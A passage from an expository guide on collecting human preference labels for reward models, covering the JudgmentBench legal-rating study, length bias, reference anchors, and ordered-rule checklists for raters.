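The gap between correlations of 0.908 and 0.150 looks much larger than the gap between win rates of 67% and 54% because the correlations pool many judgements. Each task had an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 independent raters each choose the higher level 66.9% of the time, their majority will choose it about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each rater chooses it 54.2% of the time. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang pointed out that even raters who were right 51% of the time would push the correlation towards 1 if there were enough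 of them. As with the reliability of averaged scores, a project that collects one label per pair needs the figure for single judgements, which here is the win rate.

Adding raters does not necessarily fix a flawed rubric. Their average scores will converge on the ranking the rubric produces, which may not be the intended one.

The individual criteria in these rubrics rarely separated the levels. When the researchers compared excellent and intermediate responses one criterion at a time, the excellent response earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons, the same in 75.4% and fewer in 10.5%. The other pairs of levels also tied about three-quarters of the time. Total scores varied widely, so the ties did not occur because every response scored near the maximum. Removing the deductions changed little.

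The content of the rubrics suggests a reason. The researchers examined five rubrics closely and found that 80% of the 84 criteria matched one of the six dimensions, and most of those matched completeness. Yang mentioned a rubric that awards points for citing particular phrases from a deposition transcript. An intermediate response could include all those phrases and still analyse them less deeply than an excellent one.

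Lawyers making comparisons agreed with the majority of the other raters 66.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 61.8% to 70.7%). Agreement here means preferring the same quality level, because different lawyers usually saw different versions of the responses. Pairs of lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time. Two independent raters who each chose the higher level 66.9% of the time would agree about as often (55.7%), so the study detected little agreement among the lawyers beyond a moderate shared leaning towards the higher level.

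These figures don't show which form has better inter-rater reliability. Rubric scores for identical responses had a reliability of 0.442, based on 206 overlapping assessments, but only three comparisons overlapped. JudgmentBench mainly tests validity, and only against the standard its designers constructed.

A standalone comparison would probably take longer than 1.92 minutes, because the three comparisons on a task reused the same three responses. By the last comparison, the lawyer had already read both responses, while each rubric score required reading a new one. However, a project that judges one pair per prompt would need two rubric scores for every preference label, so comparison would probably still be faster.

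### Results by years of experience

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% | 0.571 | 0.445 |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% | 0.737 | 0.156 |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% | 0.549 | 0.169 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 0.388 | 0.103 |
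| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% | 0.224 | −0.070 |

Comparing two responses did better than scoring against criteria in every experience group (two lawyers did not report their experience). The difference in win rate was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years of experience, who were close to chance with both methods.

When an audience member asked about seniority, Yang replied that the pattern was probably an artefact of the rank correlation, which depends on how many judgements the researchers pool. That helps explain why no group comes near the overall correlation of 0.908. But the win rate for comparisons falls from about 74% among lawyers with up to seven years of experience to 56% among the most senior, and pooling fewer judgements doesn't consistently lower a win rate. The fall might still be due to chance, since the most senior group had only seven lawyers.

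The most senior lawyers may also have disagreed with the intended order. If they preferred a short memo that reached its conclusion quickly, their lower win rate would reflect different standards rather than less skill. Every rater was a lawyer, so the table provides little evidence about how novices would compare with experts.

### Length and the constructed quality levels

The "correct" answer in JudgmentBench depends on whether the model followed its prompt. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the differences in quality between responses realistic. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, preferred excellent to good responses in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate ones in 67. The researchers avoided larger differences because they would have made comparison too easy. As a result, some of the lawyers' apparent mistakes may have come from pairs in which the "better" response was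 no better.

The prompt also raised or lowered all six dimensions together, whereas real legal work can be deep but imprecise, or thorough but unclear. Comparison led by a similar margin (58% to 45%) when responses mixed strengths and weaknesses, but GPT-5.4 was the only judge in this test.

Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, and excellent responses were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer response would have picked the higher-level one almost every time. The lawyers clearly did not do this, but length could still have influenced them.

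To measure how much length affected the lawyers' choices, the researchers asked 12 of them to judge revised versions of 300 of their earlier pairs. They kept each excellent response and had the model write a new lower-level response that reversed the difference in length. If the excellent response had 1,500 words and the intermediate one had 900, the new target was 2,100. The excellent response won 70.3% of the original pairs and 43.7% of the revised ones.

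Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a remainder (Q):

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance was linked to length (95% confidence interval 43.5% to 94.2%). The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent response as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the other response changed only its length. L includes some real quality if the extra words contained useful analysis, but it understates the influence of length if they were padding that made the response worse.

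On these assumptions, lawyers would choose the excellent response 57.0% of the time if both responses were equally long. That is only about three points above the rubric's overall win rate of 54.2%. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 300 pairs started with a higher win rate than the full set and longer responses may also earn more rubric points. The follow-up tested only comparisons, so nobody knows how large their advantage over rubric scoring would be if length were controlled for both methods.

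The size of the length difference seemed to matter little. The win rate was 64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer, with little regard for how much longer it was. A reward model trained on such labels could learn the same pattern.

AI judges showed the same broad pattern as the lawyers. All eight tested had higher win rates with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.0% with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. Length alone would have given 99.3%, so a high score here is weak evidence of good legal judgement.

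The study tested only one set of rubrics. A rubric that gave more points for depth and nuance might have recovered the order better, and Yang acknowledged in his talk that a full answer would require comparing preferences with the best possible rubrics. JudgmentBench therefore shows only that holistic comparisons recovered this constructed order better than these particular rubrics did, partly because of length or something closely linked to it.

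Yang and colleagues argue for keeping rubrics. A preference label records which draft won, while a completed rubric can show that the losing draft missed a deadline or invented a case. People affected by the results can inspect the criteria and check how raters applied each one. Rubrics are also easier to reuse when new models appear. The researchers cite work in medicine and science in which models trained on rubric scores did better than models trained on overall ratings. They did not train any models themselves, so it is unclear whether this would hold for law.

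### Paintings and chat responses

Zhao and colleagues used the same criteria for scoring and for pairwise comparison. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each criterion. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings on the same criteria, choosing one painting or a tie. This produced 3,750 scores and 45,900 pairwise judgements.

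The researchers then converted the marks into preferences for the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted preferences. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons and 28.7% of the converted preferences. Direct comparison had the higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations of genre and dimension.

Differences in how the experts used the scale may explain this. Although they were given written descriptions of each level and could look at reference paintings, their average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their marks at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Marking more strictly need not change which painting an expert prefers, but an expert who avoids the extremes has fewer marks to choose from and will tend to produce more ties. Comparison did not entirely remove personal habits, since some experts never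 chose a tie and one chose it for about a quarter of the judgements.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the form of the question. The order of the tasks leaves some doubt about this, because the experts always scored the paintings first and knew them better by the time they compared them.

Comparison also took far more time here, about 108 expert-hours against 7 for the marks. A single comparison took a median of 21 to 28 seconds, against 12 to 46 seconds to mark a painting on all five dimensions. But 50 paintings can form 1,225 pairs, and each expert compared 612 of them. JudgmentBench avoided this problem because three responses form only three pairs.

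Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no difference in agreement between scoring chat responses and comparing them. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 graduate students in computer science. The students scored and compared the same responses at different times, with two students per item. They had an hour of training but no definition of "quality", because the researchers wanted to leave room for personal interpretation. The students made one overall judgement in both tasks, so this study, too, isolates the difference between scoring and comparing.

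Weighted kappa was 0.38 for preferences derived from marks and 0.40 for direct preferences. When students compared responses directly, they gave the same label more often (59% of cases versus 54%), but they also chose opposite responses more often (19% versus 14%). Which method looks more reliable depends on how heavily the measure penalizes cases where one student chose a response and the other called a tie.

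Individual students were not very consistent across the two forms either. Their converted marks and direct preferences matched 60% of the time and were opposite 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the forms may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. This is possible, but some of the 40% mismatch would probably have appeared even if the form had stayed the same. The students did not repeat either form, but in the study of personalised responses described earlier, people who answered the same question twice preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

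Raters also tended to disagree on different items in the two forms. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, and the ambiguous items in the two forms overlapped by only about 25%. They tried merging both sets of labels to resolve these cases, but alpha for the preferences stayed at 0.40.

The evidence that comparison is generally more reliable than scoring against criteria is therefore modest. Comparison helped art specialists judging defined qualities but made little difference for students judging undefined ones. The studies differ in their raters, material and definitions, so they can't show which of these explains the different results.

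### Choosing and combining the forms

| What the designer needs | Form to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A preference label for two responses to one prompt | Direct comparison | The label may reflect length and gives no reason |
| A decision on whether a response is good enough | Scores against criteria | Raters may apply the scale differently |
| An explanation of why one response is better | Comparison on each criterion, or a rubric | The criteria may miss something important |
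| A ranking of many responses | Comparisons of selected pairs | The number of possible pairs grows quickly |
| A ranking with meaningful scores | Comparisons plus some absolute scores | The scores may be less reliable than the order |

A comparison can't show that both responses are bad. If two explanations of the Electoral College both give the wrong number of electors, a rater can still prefer one of them, and a reward model will learn from that choice. A project with a minimum standard needs at least one question about each response on its own, such as whether it contains a serious error.

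The painting study suggests that asking raters to compare two responses on each criterion would keep both the direct comparison and the detail of a rubric. A rater could say which necklace answer gives better reasons, which has a more suitable length and which is better overall. The overall choice is the training label, and the choices on reasons and length help the designer understand it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that raters could use a rubric to prepare for a comparison, without adding up points. They would check the criteria and then make an overall choice, which could account for something the rubric missed. The researchers also suggest using experts' comparisons to find out which criteria predict their choices. JudgmentBench did not test either idea with its lawyers. Deriving criteria from comparisons would need a check on length in particular, or the new rubric might reward long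 answers.

When a project needs scores as well as a ranking, comparisons can determine the ranking and a few marks can fix the scale. Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose marks the experts agreed on most as fixed points, and calculated scores for the rest from the comparisons. Two statistical methods gave scores that differed by an average of only 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. The choice of method therefore matters little, but this agreement is not independent evidence that the scores are right, because both methods used the same judgements.

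Whichever combination a designer chooses, the comparisons should include pairs in which the response expected to be better is shorter. The original JudgmentBench data had almost no such pairs, so the researchers had to bring lawyers back to separate a preference for quality from a preference for length.

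## Fixed reference anchors

Raters who score responses one at a time still make comparisons. In a review of research on exam marking, Meadows and Billington describe a study by Vaughan in which nine experienced raters thought aloud while grading six essays. Most remarked that one essay was better or worse than another they had read. An essay's grade could therefore depend on what the rater had read just before it. A reference anchor gives all raters the same thing to compare against.

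### Four kinds of anchor

| Anchor | Example | Difference it reduces | Differences it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of each level | "4 out of 5: answers the question and gives a reason" | Severity | Different readings of the words, habits such as avoiding extreme marks, missing knowledge |
| Example response at each level | One necklace answer that earned a 2 and another that earned a 4 | Severity and use of the scale | Responses that resemble none of the examples, missing knowledge |
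| Reference answer | An account of the Electoral College with the correct numbers | Missing knowledge | Severity, such as how much to deduct for an error |
| Fixed comparison response | One necklace answer against which raters judge all the others | Severity and use of the scale, because raters give no marks | Missing knowledge, taste, readiness to call a tie |

Anchors rarely remove a difference completely. The specialists in the painting study differed in severity despite having level descriptions and reference paintings.

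When raters compare two responses directly, each response serves as an anchor for the other, and each rater's severity mostly cancels out. A project that collects direct comparisons therefore has little use for level descriptions, but it may still need reference answers. A rater who knows that there are 538 electors can reject the fluent account that gave 270, though no such fact would settle the choice between the long and short answers about necklaces.

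### Comparing every response with the same one

Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, but comparing each response with one fixed response takes only ten comparisons. The designer can then estimate how the ten would compare with each other.

Suppose that many raters compare responses X and Y with the same anchor. X wins 60% of the time and Y wins 75%. The odds of winning are the share of wins divided by the share of losses:

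odds that X beats the anchor = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

odds that Y beats the anchor = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

odds that Y beats X = 3 / 1.5 = 2

If Y's odds of beating a fixed anchor are twice X's, Y should beat X two times in three under the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, the odds of winning are e^d, where d is the lead in score. Dividing Y's odds against the anchor by X's subtracts X's lead from Y's, so the anchor's score cancels and the result is Y's odds of beating X.

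Estimating Y's chance of beating X through an anchor is less precise than comparing the two directly. With 100 independent comparisons of each response against the anchor, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 79%. Comparing X and Y directly 100 times, half as many comparisons in total, would narrow it to about 57% to 75%. Using a fixed anchor saves work only when there are many responses to rank.

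It also works best when the anchor is close to the other responses in quality. If a response beats the anchor with probability p, each comparison provides p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the difference in their scores:

| Response beats the anchor | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match 100 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
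| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |

If the anchor is obviously poor, raters will nearly always choose whichever response is compared with it, so the designer learns little about how the responses differ from each other.

Turning single verdicts into preference labels has the same problem. If X and Y both beat the anchor, or both lose to it, the pair gets no label. If X beats the anchor 60% of the time and Y 75%, and the verdicts are independent, the two results differ only 45% of the time. Y wins two thirds of those cases, as the model predicts. If the anchor were so weak that X beat it 95% of the time, the results would differ only 7% of the time.

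Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of anchor affects AI judges' rankings in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on 750 prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on every pair of models. Models in the middle of the ranking made the best anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, rankings from the best and worst anchors differed by 0.14 in their rank correlation with the full ranking.

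The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, which beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On average, two models got different verdicts on 45% of prompts when o3 was the anchor and on 61% when o3 Mini was. The share can exceed 50% because the judges distinguished slight wins from clear ones. The researchers calculated that detecting a small difference between two models, where one wins 55% of the prompts that separate them, would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the anchor and 1,010 with o3 Mini. The benchmark has too few for either. AI judges gave all of these verdicts. Human raters might be more or less consistent, but lopsided comparisons would make it harder for them to separate models too.

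The calculation for X and Y also assumes that raters judge all responses on a single scale of quality. Suppose the anchor is a medium-length necklace answer with one reason. Raters might prefer X to the anchor because X gives more reasons, and prefer Y because Y is shorter. The two win rates would then measure different things, so they might not predict which one raters would choose between X and Y. Asking raters to compare some pairs directly would test the prediction.

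### Evidence from human raters

Personnel researchers have used example-based scales since the 1960s. A behaviourally anchored rating scale gives supervisors descriptions of specific conduct at points along the scale, not just words such as "poor" and "good". Smith and Kendall (1963), in *Retranslation of Expectations*, developed one for rating nurses. They collected examples of conduct from head nurses and asked other head nurses to match each example to the quality it was meant to illustrate. They kept only the examples that the second group matched correctly, then had nurses judge how desirable each was. The reliabilities exceeded 0.97, but they apply to the nurses' placement of the examples, not to supervisors' later ratings of their staff. When Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the research in 1975, they found little reason to think that these scales gave more reliable ratings than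 simpler ones.

Research on exams is similarly discouraging. Meadows and Billington describe American scales that gave examiners sample work at each level to match scripts against, and report that the scales did not raise agreement as much as their designers had hoped. *'Tools for the trade'* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) describes a controlled experiment in which examiners marked English papers for the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at sixteen. The mark scheme divided the marks into bands, each with a written description. One group received no example scripts, a second received examples from the middle of each band, and a third received examples that had only just reached each band. The examples came with the principal examiner's marks and the reasons for them.

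The groups did not differ significantly in how far, on average, their marks were from the principal examiner's. However, examiners with mid-band examples marked more strictly than the others. They may have treated a typical script as the minimum for its band and put slightly weaker work in the band below. AQA, one of the exam boards behind the research, also reports in its summary of the journal version that the example scripts did not improve reliability overall.

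All the examiners had a mark scheme, so the examples may have had little to add. Raters who are new to a task might benefit more from examples. Examiners do seem to value them. In a survey, 35 history examiners who had taken part in a related experiment gave example scripts an average usefulness rating of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 6.25 for the mark scheme.

*RankME* (2018) is more encouraging about anchors for generated text. Crowd workers rated sentences that three systems had written from structured data, with three workers for each of 300 outputs. They used three methods:

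- a six-point scale
- magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed number and a sentence that seems twice as good gets twice that number
- RankME, which adds a relative ranking of the systems' outputs to magnitude estimation

The researchers also varied whether workers judged all three criteria in one task or each in a separate task. The table shows the intraclass correlation, for which higher values mean more consistent ratings:

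| Criterion | Task | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Combined | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | Separate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | Combined | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Overall quality | Separate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | Combined | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness | Separate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

When workers rated each criterion in a separate task, their ratings of naturalness and overall quality were clearly more reliable with the reference sentence. The reference made little difference for informativeness, which workers could check against the data. When workers rated all the criteria in one task, the reference brought no consistent benefit, and reliability for informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.59. Separating the criteria mattered at least as much as adding the reference. On the plain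 six-point scale, which had no reference sentence, it raised the reliability of overall quality ratings from 0.02 to 0.41.

The reference sentence may not account for all of the gains, because magnitude estimation also replaced a six-point scale with an open-ended one, and the finer scale might have raised reliability by itself. Isolating the anchor's effect would require a group that used the open-ended scale without a reference sentence.

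### Evidence from model raters

Two recent studies give clearer results for anchors, but in both of them the raters who used the anchors were AI models.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to score essays that people had already scored on the same criteria. In one condition, the model scored each criterion in a separate request. In another, it also received extra context and three example essays with high, medium and low scores. They measured agreement with the human scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

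With GPT-4o, the examples and context raised agreement on all 13 combinations of essay question and criterion, by between 0.012 and 0.110. A uniform shift in the marks doesn't affect tau, so the additions must have changed how the model ordered the essays, not just how strictly it marked them. With Llama, agreement rose significantly on two combinations and fell significantly on three. On a second task, checking whether responses followed instructions, the additions hardly changed agreement for GPT-4o (0.464 to 0.471) and slightly lowered it for Llama (0.445 to 0.426). This may be because, as Huynh and colleagues note, the example essays answered the same question as the essays the model had to score, while the examples in the second task came with different yes/no questions.

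Only the models received the edited rubrics, so the human scores stayed the same throughout. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether examples make people agree with each other more. At most, it suggests that examples can help a newcomer reproduce an existing group's judgements, and that would still need testing with human newcomers.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used reference answers one step earlier, when writing the rubric. They had AI models write a list of criteria for each medical question, either with or without a reference answer to work from. A model judge then used these lists to score responses while another model was in training. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by doctors:

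| What guided the judge during training | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, without a rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a person | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Part of the gap between 32.0% and 35.9% may depend on which model wrote the rubric. In a separate comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%.

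Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges' accuracy directly, on about 3,000 pairs. Each pair contained an answer approved by clinicians and a version that a model had deliberately made worse. Judges preferred the approved answer most often when they had rubrics based on reference answers, less often with rubrics written without them, and least often with no rubric. If the reference answers were the approved answers, the test favoured the rubrics based on them, because the criteria would describe the response the judge was supposed to choose. The result is evidence about validity, at least for model judges, but not about agreement between human raters, because no people applied the rubrics.

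### How anchors fail

An anchor can raise agreement by leading all raters to the same mistake. If the reference account of the Electoral College gave 270 as the number of electors, raters who trusted it would all reject the correct answer, 538.

The choice of examples can also change which response scores higher. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), two groups of raters scored the same pieces of writing with the same rubric. One group's examples came from the pupils' own school grade, while the other's came from three grades. The groups ranked the writing differently as well as giving it different scores, and the researchers attributed this to the examples, not to one group being stricter overall. A change in ranking matters more for preference labels than a change in strictness, because it can reverse a label derived from the scores.

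Raters may also penalise good responses that don't look like the anchor. One question in *Rubrics as Rewards* is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents) but recommends starting with about 150. The rubric written from it makes "about 150 mEq" an essential criterion. A well-reasoned response with a different initial dose would fail this criterion, even if a doctor would accept it. The model wrote this narrow criterion even though the researchers had told it that the reference answer was not necessarily exhaustive.

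Raters can have the same reaction without a written anchor, because they bring their own idea of a normal response. Meadows and Billington cite a study by Freedman in which raters agreed closely about students' essays but disagreed strongly about essays by professional writers. The professionals knew too much and sometimes defied the task, so they did not write as the raters expected students to. Example responses that all share one style could strengthen these expectations.

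A label suggested by a model is also an anchor, and probably a stronger one, since the rater only has to accept it. Suppose two raters each choose the better response 70% of the time, independently. They will agree on 58% of pairs (0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30). Now suppose a model that is also right 70% of the time suggests labels, and each rater accepts them without checking on a random half of the pairs. The raters will still be right 70% of the time, but they will agree on 68.5% of pairs. Their agreement with the model will rise even more, from 58% to 79%, making the model seem more accurate than it is.

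Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found this kind of effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. Annotators who saw suggestions from a language model were no faster than those who worked alone, but they felt more confident. They followed the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels, and models appeared more accurate when evaluated against those labels. The tasks did not involve choosing between two responses, but suggestions probably affect preference labels too.

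### Choosing, testing and replacing anchors

A designer should first find out how raters disagree. If raters rank responses in the same order but give them different marks, descriptions of each level or example responses may help, or the designer could switch to direct comparison. If raters miss factual errors, they need reference answers checked by someone with relevant knowledge. If they notice the same things but weigh them differently, an anchor can only hide the disagreement by nudging everyone towards the designer's preference, so it is better to state that preference as an explicit rule.

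Example responses should answer the same kind of prompt as the responses that raters will judge. Each level should ideally have at least two examples, with different lengths and approaches, so that raters don't mistake one style for the standard. In JudgmentBench, the better response was nearly always the longer one, and examples with the same pattern would teach raters to reward length. Each example also needs a short explanation of its mark, including whether it is typical of its level or only just reaches it. Smith and Kendall's method provides an inexpensive way to check the examples before labelling starts. People who haven't seen the marks assign each example to a level, and any example they place at the wrong level is dropped.

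To test an anchor, the designer can randomly assign raters to judge the same responses with or without it. Higher agreement alone doesn't justify keeping the anchor, so the designer should also compare both groups' labels with those of experts who never saw it, and check whether it made raters stricter or changed how they ranked the responses. The test set should include good responses that look nothing like the anchor and poor ones that closely resemble it. If agreement rises but raters start rejecting the unusual good responses, the anchor has made the labels more reliable but less valid. Designers should test model suggestions the same way, and have raters record their own choice before seeing one.

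For a fixed comparison, a small trial can rule out bad anchors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only ten prompts to estimate how informative each anchor was. With at least three models to compare, the estimates correlated above 0.86 with the results from the full set, and the strongest and weakest models were consistently among the three least informative anchors. The researchers recommend comparing all pairs directly when there are only two or three models.

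An anchor that starts in the middle of the quality range won't stay there if the models improve. Once most responses beat it 90% of the time, each comparison provides only about a third as much information as one between evenly matched responses. Before replacing the anchor, the designer should have raters compare it with the new one, so that results from the two periods can be put on one scale. If the new anchor beats the old one 70% of the time, its odds of winning are 2.33. A response that beat the old anchor 60% of the time, at odds of 1.5, should then have odds of 1.5 / 2.33 = 0.64 against the new one, or a win rate of about 39%. Raters can check this on a sample of old responses. If the observed rate is far from 39%, the new anchor has probably changed what raters pay attention to, and the old and new labels should not be combined in one ranking without further checks.

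## Rules, checklists and decision procedures

The instruction "choose the more helpful response" leaves raters to decide what makes a response helpful and what to do when a response is better in one way and worse in another. With a rule-based procedure, the designer settles both questions before labelling starts. Raters then usually agree more, but a mistake in the rules can affect every label.

### Turning "more helpful" into questions

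Suppose a designer wants labels for everyday writing requests, such as emails and notices. A helpful response does no harm, contains what the user asked for, keeps to the user's limits and needs no corrections. The designer rewrites each quality as a yes/no question and puts the questions in order of priority:

1. Is the response free of errors and advice that could cause serious harm?
2. Does it include everything the prompt asks for?
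3. Does it keep to every limit in the prompt, such as a maximum length?
4. Is it free of spelling mistakes and unfilled placeholders?

The rater answers all four questions for both responses, then finds the first question on which the answers differ and prefers the response with the "yes". If all the answers match, the rater chooses the response they would rather send, or records a tie if they have no preference.

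The designer then adds exceptions. If both responses fail question 1, the rater marks the pair as unusable. A response may exceed a word limit by up to 10%. If the prompt asks for something impossible, a response passes question 2 if it explains this and does the part that is possible. A few borderline examples show raters what passes and what fails. For instance, two restaurants are too few for a user who wants "a few suggestions", but an address without a postcode counts as an address.

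*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) checks that a criterion covers only one behaviour, contains no contradictions, can be judged from the material supplied, defines concretely what passes and what fails, and makes clear when it applies. "Is the response warm and concise?" covers two behaviours, so a rater has no correct answer for a response that is warm but long. Raters can answer "Is the dose correct?" only if they know the correct dose or have a reference answer.

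Question 2 is also demanding for raters when a prompt has many parts. For the benchmark *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write a separate checklist for each prompt, with two to ten yes/no items (usually four to six). Some items cover requirements that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. The experts wrote the items without seeing the responses, so they could not design a checklist around a favourite, but they also could not foresee every way in which a response might go wrong.

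### One pair, two labels

A user asks for a note telling the neighbours about a party on Saturday. The note should say that the party ends at 11 pm, give the phone number 555 0142 in case of noise, and be no longer than 30 words.

| Response | Text | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hi neighbours! I'm having a party on Saturday, and it will end at 11 pm. Sorry in advance for any noise, and thank you for your patience. | 27 words |
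| B | Hi neighbours! I'm having a party on Saturday, and it will end at 11 pm. If the noise bothers you before then, please call or text me on 555 0142 and I'll turn the music down. | 36 words |

A careful rater would answer the four questions like this:

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free of serious harm? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Everything the prompt asks for? | No, the phone number is missing | Yes |
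| 3. Within every limit? | Yes | No, even with the 10% allowance |
| 4. Free of mistakes and placeholders? | Yes | Yes |

The answers first differ on question 2, so B wins. If the designer swaps questions 2 and 3, the answers first differ on the word limit, and A wins. Raters observe the same things in both cases, and those who carefully follow the same version will agree perfectly. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to put content above limits with the original order, and the reverse with the swapped order.

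The original order seems better for this note because the neighbours can't complain to the host without a phone number, while six extra words do little harm. If the note were for an online noticeboard that rejects anything over 30 words, the limit should come first. A small change to an exception can matter as much as the order. With an allowance of 20% instead of 10%, B would pass question 3 and win under either order.

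### Ordered rules, weights and a free final choice

Instead of ordering the questions, the designer could give them points, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let the higher total win. B would then beat A by 8 points to 7. Swapping the points for questions 2 and 3 would reverse the result, just as swapping their order did.

Weights differ from ordered rules because small faults can add up. Suppose one note lacks the phone number but is otherwise fine, while another has the number but is too long and contains a spelling mistake. The note with the number wins under the ordered rules, but both notes score 7 with the points above. A weighted checklist always matches the ordered rules only if each weight is larger than all the lower weights combined, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1.

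Ordered rules have the opposite weakness, because a small difference on a higher-ranked question outweighs any difference on the questions below it. If completeness ranks above style and length, a response that omits one of ten requested details loses to one that includes all ten but is clumsy and far too long. OpenAI softens this with an exception for responses that are much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless.

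Short lists of rules also leave many pairs undecided. In JudgmentBench, the study of legal work, pairs tied on individual criteria about three-quarters of the time. If a list had four questions and each independently produced ties that often, 32% of pairs would have no winner.

A third method, which the JudgmentBench researchers also suggested, is to have raters complete the checklist and then make a free overall choice. B's friendly offer to turn the music down could then count in its favour. But raters can also ignore their own answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues observed this in AI judges that had correct, expert-written checklists, and people may well do the same. One judge marked a response as failing a mandatory requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Another marked both responses as failing a mandatory item, then counted the items each had passed. On a different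 prompt, both responses passed every item and the checklist had no rule for ties, so a judge made up an extra criterion.

| Method | What determines the label | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered rules | The first question with different answers | Policies with clear priorities | A small difference can outweigh everything below it |
| Weighted checklist | The higher total | Qualities that can make up for each other | Minor merits can outweigh a serious fault |
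| Checklist, then overall choice | The rater's judgement after answering | Tasks whose important qualities are hard to list in full | Raters can ignore their own answers |

A sensible default is to use ordered rules for the two or three qualities that nothing should outweigh, and a free choice for the rest. Raters should give a short reason whenever their choice goes against most of their answers. This advice rests on reasoning rather than a direct test, because the main experiments compare explicit rules with vaguer instructions, not the three methods with one another.

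### How much explicit rules raise agreement

The clearest evidence that detailed rules raise agreement is now several years old. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Only the instructions differed:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
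| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.72% | 0.78 |

Telling raters to apply criteria that consisted only of a short definition had no visible effect. Those raters also tended to disagree about the same posts as raters who gave their personal feelings, so they were probably still using their own standards. Detailed guidelines cut disagreement from about 26% to 6%.

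The figures imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of labels with detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two groups, so the higher agreement didn't come from raters giving nearly every post the same label. The experiment can't show which parts of the guidelines helped, or whether the guidelines define hate speech well. The raters judged single posts, so the effect on choices between two responses could be larger or smaller.

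In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) wrote 23 narrow rules and tested them on Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web for evidence. Each rule was short enough to understand on its own. One rule was "Do not offer financial advice", with an exception for general questions about investment. Raters tried to make the model break one particular rule and then judged whether it had.

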